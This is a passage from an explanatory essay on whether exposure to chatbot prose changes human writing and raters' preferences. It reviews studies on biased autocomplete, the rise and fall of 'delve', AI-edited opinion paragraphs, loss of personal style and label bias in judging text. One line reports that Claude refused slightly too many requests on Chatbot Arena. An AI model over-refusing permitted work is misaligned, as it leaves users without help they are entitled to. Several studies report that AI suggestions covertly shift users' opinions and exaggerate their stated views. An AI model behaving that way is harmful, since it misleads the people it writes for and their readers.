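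People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Convenience explains some of this effect, because it was largest among people who finished quickly, but it persisted among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant (d = 0.22). The negative assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Simply having an assistant wouldn't explain shifts in opposite directions. The main question again came within minutes of the writing, as the whole study took about six minutes on average.

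Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who agreed with its side, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before the study, their answers had also shifted slightly towards the assistant's side. Some people seem to have misremembered their earlier opinion. If so, asking raters whether their standards have changed won't tell us much.

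One explanation is that people who write a claim down come to believe it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of co-writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests another. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they considered. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger set of experiments in March 2026, on subjects such as standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the experiments had over 2,500 participants, and that the biased AI suggestions moved their views more than pre-written arguments did. The shift appeared within the study. Most participants called the suggestions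 reasonable and balanced, according to The Transmitter.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers told some people in advance that the suggestions would be biased and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman told Scientific American.

Warnings may have worked better in the tissue experiments because a suspicious participant could look at the sample again and apply the rule. Someone who suspects that an assistant has swayed their view of the death penalty has nothing similar to check. Raters who decide which of two answers reads better are closer to the second case, so a line in their guidelines about AI bias may not help much.

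### How far this applies to judging writing

The effect may be weaker when people judge writing. People in the tissue experiments applied a rule they had learned minutes earlier, whereas a rater's idea of a good paragraph rests on years of reading. The AI also gave a verdict on every sample, while people who read chatbot answers mostly see examples without verdicts. The Stable Diffusion experiment is closer to reading chatbot answers, but its participants probably learned what a typical financial manager looks like. A rater can likewise learn that chatbot answers usually have headings without coming to like them.

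The opinion experiments used real prose, but they measured people's views on the topic and did not test whether people had come to prefer essays written like the assistant's. The next section describes a picture-naming experiment on word choice, which measures language more directly.

On the other hand, raters often compare two answers that are about equally good, much like the evenly balanced tissue samples. A small learned preference for lists or a confident tone could then decide which one they choose. In the tissue task, the balanced samples were also the ones where warnings made no detectable difference.

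The experiments that removed the AI also give a rough estimate of L, the fraction of the way that raters move towards the models. In the tissue task, a person who had fully adopted the AI's bias would have got every critical sample wrong. In the three experiments in the table, people who had used the AI without a warning moved between 14% and 28% of the way from the error rate of people who had not yet used it to an error rate of 100%. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, participants moved about 11% of the way from their original choices to the generator's 85%. These figures happen to lie between the invented values of 0.1 and 0.3 in the first section's table.

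These estimates are for judgments of faces and tissue samples made within minutes of exposure, and the effect may fade long before a company trains its next model. But a rater who reads chatbot answers every working day is exposed again each day, so the effect wouldn't need to last long to influence the labels.

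## ChatGPT's vocabulary in human writing and speech

ChatGPT's early versions used a few rare words, above all "delve", far more often than people did, so its influence on human language is unusually easy to trace. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these words became more common in scientific papers and, to a lesser extent, in unscripted speech. The public has now been reading them for years, whereas the laboratory studies of bias lasted minutes. But a scientist can pick up "delve" without thinking it improves a sentence, so word counts are evidence of people's habits and only indirect evidence of their standards.

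### The rise in scientific papers

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. They excluded words whose spread could be explained by a scientific advance or a world event, such as "omicron". They also had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept a word only if ChatGPT used it significantly more than the human authors had. That left 21 words. The use of "mash" had also grown tenfold, but they left it out because ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it.

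Researchers use the term "excess vocabulary" for words that appear more often than earlier years would predict. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated this excess across millions of biomedical abstracts and found that a small set of words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 (recounted in Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026). The change in news writing was milder. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words became 15% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while matched baseline words became 4.5% less common. The AI-associated words declined in eight of the 34 languages.

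These counts don't show that people's own vocabulary changed, because an author who asks ChatGPT to polish a paragraph can publish the word "delve" without starting to use it themselves.

Some of the change in writing also started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Words typical of AI spiked around 2024 and then faded. But the shift towards more complex words began before any author could have used a chatbot, and Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated it. Vocabulary at CHI grew more varied, contrary to the common worry that AI editing erases individual style. Almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words had also been rising before ChatGPT, so a simple comparison of 2020 with 2024 overstates ChatGPT's effect.

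### Measuring ChatGPT's influence on speech

Speech is better evidence than writing, since nobody can paste a chatbot's text into an unscripted conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 abstracts with 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both, but the increase was smaller in the talks. Speakers may have used a chatbot to prepare their slides or notes, though.

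Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied podcasts, and the current version of their paper covers episodes up to April 2026. To find ChatGPT's favourite words, they asked GPT models to polish, improve or clarify human-written scientific abstracts. They then compared the share of documents containing each word before and after the edit. A word's GPT score is the difference in log-odds:

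GPT score = ln[p_GPT ÷ (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human ÷ (1 − p_human)],

where p is the share of documents containing the word. As a made-up example, suppose that a word appears in 1% of the human abstracts and 20% of the edited ones. Its odds rise from about 0.01 to 0.25, or roughly 25-fold, and its score is about 3.2. A word that GPT neither favours nor avoids scores zero. Nobody knows which models and prompts people actually used, so Yakura and colleagues calculated each score under 1,000 random mixtures and took the median. "Delve" scored above 4, which means that editing multiplied its odds by more than 54.

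They then removed scripted podcasts, first by requiring at least two speakers and four exchanges within a ten-minute slice. Two hosts can still read from a script, so three coders rated 399 episodes by their filler words, repetitions and hesitations, and the researchers trained an audio classifier on the ratings. It was about 90% accurate on episodes held back for testing, so some scripted episodes must have got through. The final collection had 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of talk. A language model also checked the meaning of each occurrence of the words under study, so that Taylor Swift's name didn't count as a use of "swift".

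To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used synthetic control. They started with words that had GPT scores near zero and left out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", because people might use a synonym less as they used "delve" more. From the rest, they chose the 100 words whose use had followed the path most similar to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. An algorithm then found the weighted average of these "donor" words that best matched the use of "delve" up to the release. The same weighted average after the release is the counterfactual, the estimated use of "delve" without ChatGPT. If "delve" appeared in 1.5% of episodes one month and the counterfactual was 1%, the estimated effect would be a 50% increase.

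The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the donor words, which is hard to guarantee because it could influence any word. As a check, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure with each of the 100 donor words in place of "delve". Large gaps for these words would have suggested that the method finds an effect for any word.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

From month 13 to month 18 after ChatGPT's release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more often than in the counterfactual (95% interval 22% to 63%). None of the 100 donors showed as strong an effect, so the p-value is 0.010, the lowest the test allows.

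| Podcast category | Months 13–18 after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in education narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.06), the rise across categories was weak, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline of 7%. So the effect was strongest where people were probably reading the most AI text. That fits the idea that exposure caused it, but the podcast data don't include who used ChatGPT, and a host may have learned the word from a chatbot, a paper or a colleague.

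Use of other words rose along with "delve". Yakura and colleagues examined 3,535 words and found that use of 28 of the 36 with the highest GPT scores accelerated after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly. Use of the other eight slowed, two clearly. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster than before, relative to their controls, a much smaller effect than the one for "delve". When the researchers repeated the test using each of 28 earlier months as the release date, the acceleration disappeared, which suggests that although these words may already have been on the rise, their growth in speech didn't speed up until ChatGPT arrived.

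Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" held their gains. By then people were discussing "delve" as a sign of AI, and speakers may have dropped it to avoid sounding like a chatbot. But the models also changed. When GPT-3.5 edited research abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o, which became the free default in May 2024, multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 by 0.7, which means that GPT-5 uses the word less than people do. Someone who copied whichever model was current would also have ended up below the old baseline.

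Some evidence suggests that people avoid words they associate with ChatGPT. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) notes that "significant", which attracted less comment than "delve", kept spreading in academic writing after "delve" declined. In her experiment, participants edited a news article to make it sound more human than the output of a simulated model that had learned from earlier participants' edits. They found changes to make in every round, but the texts' vocabulary became less varied.

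A rater who learns to mark down "delve" has also taken a criterion from AI, but uses it to penalize the feature rather than reward it, so L in the loop model from the first section would be negative. With L = −0.1 and a = 1.5, raters' taste for the feature shrinks by 5% per generation. Public awareness of a model's habits can therefore counteract the loop, but only for habits that people notice, and the continued use of "showcase" suggests that they don't notice them all.

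### Choosing the chatbot's word

Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change a person's vocabulary, which podcasts can't show. Each person played 12 rounds of a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six pictures, the player picked it out, and then the player described the same picture aloud. For each player, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". Because the assignment was random, the players' existing habits can't explain the average result.

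During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time, though they could also use both or neither. They then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, and described new pictures for an imagined future player with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, against 23% for the alternative, so about four-fifths of the gap between the two words carried over. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

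Finally, the players saw pictures with both words beside them and chose the word they would prefer to use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. This result matters more for raters than the spoken descriptions do. A person describing a picture may say "mug" because it comes to mind first, but with both words on the screen, nobody has to search their memory, and the choice is much like a preference label. Without the game, people would have chosen the chatbot's word half the time on average. The chatbot had used it every time, so the players moved 26% of the way towards the chatbot. That is near the top of the 11% to 28% range in the experiments with faces and tissue samples.

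The choice may still reflect memory more than taste. The players had just read each word several times and often said it themselves, and a word can seem better because it is fresh in the mind. Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, in which repetition strengthens a word's place in long-term memory, but a test within minutes can't distinguish that from a short-lived boost. They acknowledge that a single session captures only an early signal. A second test a week later, with no further contact with the chatbot, would be much more informative. The podcasts cover years, but people kept reading AI text throughout, so the recordings don't show how long a habit lasts without exposure either.

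Choosing a label for a picture is also different from grading someone else's answer. A player who now prefers "mug" might never mark down a text that says "cup".

### Whether human feedback taught models these words

If raters taught the models to say "delve", their choices produced the vocabulary that they and everyone else later absorbed. GPT-3.5's raters could not have learned a taste for such words from ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet, but they may have picked up some of it from the earlier model outputs they graded.

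Juzek and Ward's 2024 paper tested several explanations. Ordinary training text is an unlikely source, since the 21 words were far rarer in the human writing they checked than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Some commentators had suggested that the words came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in samples of different varieties of English. The samples were fairly small, about a million words for most varieties.

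Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, and the result was inconclusive. People significantly preferred the other version when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, but had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. Forcing ChatGPT to insert the words may also have affected the result by making those abstracts worse.

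Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the test. They first compared two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.2, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. When both continued the same PubMed abstracts, the later version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Juzek and Ward then had the later version write many abstracts from the same notes, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many more of the words it overused. They removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words, including "delve". Because companies often hire raters in poorer countries, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from such countries, 90% of them from Africa.

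After excluding careless participants, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% went to the abstract with more of the favoured words. They report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their second model allows for differences between people and between pairs and also estimates 52.4%, but they tested that estimate against zero instead of 50%, the value for no preference. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

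Even if the preference is real, it may be too weak to explain the models' behaviour. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. Under the formula in the first section, with a penalty strength b of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the preferred kind of text by about 2.6. To reach the 29-fold increase in "underscore", b would have to be below 0.03. The participants also chose between abstracts that differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was presumably even weaker.

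The words could instead come from training on example answers, the stage before preference training. Llama's later version had been through both stages, so Juzek and Ward's comparison can't separate their effects. *The One-Word Census* (2026) separates them for OLMo, an open model whose makers release a version from each stage. Asked 200 times to pick a word, the 32-billion-parameter version never answered "serendipity" before it was trained on example answers, and did so 14% of the time afterward. Preference training cut the share to 7%, and further reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. Part of the initial rise reflects the model learning to answer questions at all, and one-word answers may not show which words a model overuses in prose. Still, preference training made the model use a favorite word less in this case. If the same is true of "delve", the words could pass from model to model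 through example answers, most of which models now write, with little help from raters' choices.

Public awareness of AI's habits further complicates the human-feedback account. In the 2025 experiment, people chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and say it needs more data. The pattern resembles the earlier reaction to "delve". If real raters react the same way, training on their labels would lead the next model to avoid the words people have learned to recognize.

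It is also unclear why the participants preferred the other words. ChatGPT had been available for over two years by the time of the experiment, and people who had read a lot of its prose may have come to like its vocabulary. Juzek and Ward suggest other reasons, such as that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that the words were already spreading among young people, who do much of the rating. Preference labels from before ChatGPT's release would help to separate these explanations, because if raters in 2021 already chose answers with more of these words, their taste can't have come from ChatGPT.

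## Writers and readers who prefer AI-assisted text

Choosing a chatbot's paragraph over your own is a judgement about quality, unlike picking up a word it uses often, which is a habit. In a large British experiment, writers usually preferred an AI's version of their political opinions to their own. In another study, ordinary readers slightly preferred chatbots' literary prose to that of trained writers. As the first section explained, such preferences alone don't show that AI has changed anyone's standard.

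### Why writers chose the AI's paragraph

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 British adults write political opinions with and without AI. Another 11,091 people judged the paragraphs without knowing how the writers had produced them.

In the main study, 1,501 of the writers each responded to three proposals, such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT was then given the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The writers edited the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their view to someone.

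Writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI's just to save effort. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better. They edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small.

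The readers' ratings cast some doubt on that explanation. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings of each writer's own paragraph and the AI's version, leaving out cases where the writer had preferred their own. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI's version 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. It also made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Judged against what the writers had said about themselves, these impressions were less accurate for the AI's version. A writer can therefore feel that a paragraph expresses their view better even though it gives readers a less accurate idea of that view.

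The writers knew which paragraph came from the AI, so their opinion of AI could have affected their choice. The readers didn't know, and they also found the AI's paragraphs clearer and more informative. The AI helped weak writing most. Apparent confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence, and by 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Someone who has struggled to fill 100 words on an assigned topic has good reason to prefer a fuller version, whether or not they have read much AI text. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arise because developers train models to produce what human raters favour.

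### A more faithful assistant was less popular

Writers were happy for AI to make their writing clearer, but most did not want it to make their opinions seem more extreme. To find out whether they accepted the exaggeration because they didn't know about it, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them warnings, including one that AI tends to make writers' political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

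Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments described earlier. But a writer can't tell from a general warning whether a particular paragraph is exaggerated. Showing the writer how readers had interpreted that paragraph would be a stronger test.

The researchers next tried to make the AI exaggerate less. Instructing it to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help. They then trained two reward models on the readers' ratings. One predicted the position readers would see in an AI paragraph, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the position they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and the software chose the one whose predicted position best matched the writer's, penalizing exaggeration more than toning down.

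As a made-up example, suppose the writer's own paragraph would come across as 70 out of 100 in favour of a proposal, and three candidates as 85, 74 and 66. The 74 and the 66 are equally close to 70, so the software picks the 66 because it is more moderate.

With 769 new writers, this method cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also cut how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers tend to see people with extreme opinions as confident and clear, so choosing more moderate paragraphs also removed about a quarter of the AI's boost to confidence and clarity.

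A developer who keeps whichever assistant users accept more often would therefore keep the one with the more extreme and confident style, even if users' taste never changed.

Readers may also reward this style. In a further study, 802 people decided how much of 20p to send to a paragraph's writer. They were told that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some. On average, they sent 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p where the AI had changed readers' impressions most and 0.58p where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that the distortion itself makes writers seem trustworthy. But the AI changed impressions most when the original was weak, so the larger difference may partly reflect worse human paragraphs.

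### Do assisted writers sound alike?

If many people accept similar AI suggestions, their writing may become more alike, which could change what readers think of as normal prose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards American style, and Padmakumar and He (2024) found less diversity in essays people wrote with a language model.

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measure the loss of personal style by testing whether a program can still identify a text's author after an AI has rewritten it. They call their measure the idiolect erasure rate, an idiolect being one person's characteristic way of using language:

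erasure rate = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the rewritten texts.

The invented example below uses a single style feature, the number of contractions per 100 words. The program compares a new message's rate with each writer's usual rate and attributes the message to the writer whose rate is closest.

| Writer | Usual rate | New message | Same message after AI rewrite | Program's guess after rewrite |
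|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Ana |
| Ben | 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | Ana |
| Chloe | 7 | 7.4 | 1.5 | Ana |

The program identifies all three authors from the original messages but only Ana after the rewrite, and only because the assistant happens to write like her. One in three is no better than guessing. The erasure rate is 100% − 33%, or 67 percentage points.

Real attribution programs use many features at once. Malik and Awan's main program picked the correct author of a blog post from 50 bloggers 81.5% of the time. After an AI had rewritten the posts for clarity and professionalism, the program was right only 15% of the time (guessing would give 2%). For workplace emails by 20 people, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. Its accuracy hardly fell for news articles, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the program could use the topic to identify the writer. Correcting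 only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy much less than a full rewrite did.

Malik and Awan also compared the rewritten texts with each other and found that they had become harder to tell apart. They needed this comparison because a high erasure rate doesn't prove that writers sound alike, since garbling every message in a different way would also make the program fail.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found a similar convergence with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, and all three changed all 13 of the measured style features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. The models removed contractions from transcripts of speech but slightly increased them in recollections that were already formal, so the stories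 moved towards a common style from both sides. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

The vocabulary within each story became more varied even as the stories became more alike. The growing variety of words in CHI papers, mentioned in the previous section, therefore doesn't rule out that their authors are writing more like one another.

A human editor also removes quirks, and Malik and Awan say that future work should compare AI rewriting with human editing. Some of the convergence in published writing began before chatbots. For *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained language models to guess authors' native language from the English abstracts of research papers. One model's accuracy across eight language groups fell from 72.8% for papers published up to 2015 to 63.3% for those from 2023 to 2025. The drop from the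 earliest papers to those from 2016 to 2022 was statistically significant, but the further drop after 2022 was not. Utami and Sasano suspect that the trend started with better machine translation, which became widely available around 2016. Recent language models could still strengthen the trend, because accuracy fell more when they rewrote the abstracts than it had over the whole period.

Like the word counts in scientific papers, these results don't show whether people keep the style when they write without AI, or come to prefer it in other people's writing.

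### Ordinary readers and trained writers disagree

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, imitate the literary prose of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work and a summary of what the passage should contain.

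The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. General readers favoured the AI passages on writing quality (odds ratio 1.82), while the trained writers strongly favoured the human ones (odds ratio 0.13).

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the probability of choosing the AI passage, the ratio is

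[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²,

which is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 1.82 is about 1.35, so general readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time. The trained writers' preference, which the paper calls six- to eight-fold, means that they chose the human passage for quality a little under three times as often as the AI's. The same conversion reproduces the percentages that the paper gives for the fine-tuned AI, in the last column of the table.

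| Readers | AI given instructions and samples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 (AI chosen about 27% of the time) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The general readers hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality for the first kind of AI passage was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their 57% is therefore an average of very different choices, and it does not show that chatbots had taught them a shared standard.

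Their reasons don't suggest that their taste came from AI either. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed comments by the same 28 trained writers and 131 general readers. General readers often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, qualities a reader could want without ever having used a chatbot. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice and to specific images, and disliked prose that explained too much.

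After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the collected books of each of 30 living authors, the trained writers' preferences changed, and they slightly favored its passages over the human ones. The fine-tuning seems to have removed much of the usual chatbot style. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages by the ordinary models but only 3% of those by the fine-tuned ones.

General readers liked the fine-tuned passages even more than the ordinary AI ones. If they had adopted the usual chatbot style as their standard for good prose, removing it should have made them like the AI passages less. This is some of the better evidence against a learned taste for that style, at least in fiction. It isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may have improved the passages in other ways, and the two comparisons used different models and authors. People may also prefer a different style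 in novels than in emails.

The trained writers' dislike of ordinary AI prose is harder to explain. The more confidently Pangram identified a passage as AI, the less likely they were to choose it. Measured style features, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this relationship. The writers may have learned to recognize chatbot style and mark it down, as some people do with "delve", or they may have been applying an older dislike of clichés. Their standards were also learned. One of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI makes writing more uniform, much as American creative-writing programmes do.

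### What changes when readers see a label

People judge the same text differently when they think they know who wrote it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They showed 556 people an English translation of one of Queneau's versions beside GPT-4's attempt at the same style, and asked which matched the style better. Some participants saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's text.

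| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same, so the labels caused the difference of 13.7 percentage points between people who saw correct labels and people who saw swapped ones. Queneau's reputation may explain some of this difference, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels and found similar results, but only with the language models.

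*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of bias in people when texts carried generic labels. Raters couldn't tell human and AI texts apart in a blind test of rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. But they favoured texts labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

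The bias is also hard to remove. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI was involved in a piece of creative writing lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2%. Presenting the AI as a collaborator or making it seem more human didn't reliably reduce the penalty. The researchers don't know whether it will shrink as AI writing becomes more common.

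Labels don't affect every response to a text, though. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference to how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels. People may care more about who wrote a text when they are asked to appreciate the writing than when they are considering an argument.

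People may also be able to ignore a label when the task gives them something to check. One of Queneau's versions avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. People rejected GPT-4's text more often when it was labeled as human, although only about 30 people judged it in each condition. The language models chose GPT-4's text 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% with swapped ones, and some wrongly praised it for avoiding the letter.

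Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed the bias against AI writing from people, partly through preference data. If so, the influence runs from people to AI, and the bias has become stronger in the models. Developers who use models as judges should hide from them which texts an AI wrote.

The label matters less for human raters than these experiments might suggest, because raters usually compare two models' answers, and a general dislike of AI writing favours neither. That dislike could affect the result when a rater compares a model's answer with a person's, or suspects that only one of the answers came from AI. People can also say they dislike AI prose and still choose it when they don't know its source, which is another reason not to rely on asking them whether their taste has changed.

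### Testing whether exposure caused the preference

Researchers could test whether exposure to AI caused these preferences by comparing how heavy and light AI users judge the same pairs of unlabeled texts. A difference between the groups might not be due to exposure, however, because people who already like AI prose are more likely to become heavy users. Heavy users are also better at recognizing AI text, so hiding the labels may not make the test blind for them.

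Repeating a test over time would help show whether people's taste for AI prose is growing. Röttger and colleagues ran the same writing task twice, with the same three assistants. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph 63.0% of the time in June and July 2025. In November and December, writers who saw no warning preferred it 57.8% of the time. A growing taste for AI prose would have raised the figure, but the second group had only 170 writers, so the fall may be due to chance. Also, 1,469 people rated paragraphs in both the main study and the study on reducing exaggeration, about five months apart. The second study used new paragraphs. If it had included some of the old ones, the researchers could have checked whether the same people judged the same texts differently.

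Writers interviewed by Chakrabarty and Dhillon questioned their own standards after contact with AI. A few weeks after the blind comparisons, the researchers showed 21 of the trained writers examples in which a judge had preferred an AI passage, including some where the judge was the writer being interviewed. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and picked the easier passage over the more distinctive one. Such doubts might make a person stricter about smooth prose and so less favourable to AI. But the interviewer asked directly whether the discovery had affected their confidence, which may have encouraged them to express doubt. The writers also didn't judge new passages afterwards.

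A randomized experiment like the one Chen and colleagues propose could settle the question. Researchers would recruit people who rarely use chatbots and give half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant for their everyday writing for a month. Both groups would judge pairs of texts blind at the start, at the end, and again after another month without the assistant. The texts in each pair should differ only in style, because otherwise people may choose the more informative one.

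This study needn't be huge. Suppose the control group chose the AI style 57% of the time, as the general readers did with literary prose, and the group that used the assistant for a month chose it 62% of the time. The researchers would need about 1,500 independent choices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person judged 20 pairs, that would take 75 people per group, or perhaps 150, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

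## Formatting and length in votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot answers often contain bullet points, headings and bold type. On public websites where people vote on pairs of answers, longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. Voters may prefer them because chatbots have taught people to expect such answers, but they may also find them easier to use or take the formatting as a sign of care.

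### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena and similar sites turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each chatbot a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

This is the reward model's formula from the first section, except that the score belongs to a whole chatbot instead of a single answer. Logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes, and two chatbots' scores can be compared even if raters never compared the two directly. Suppose A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C equally often. Each has odds of 2 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

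The sites then put the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β ÷ ln(10).

A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. Giving each chatbot a single rating is a simplification, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) presents evidence that it doesn't fit all of Chatbot Arena's votes.

A rating also doesn't show why people liked a chatbot. In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, above models that most specialists considered stronger. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini favoured lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests.

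### How style control works

LMSYS, the organization that ran Chatbot Arena, responded with style control, a statistical adjustment that it introduced in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

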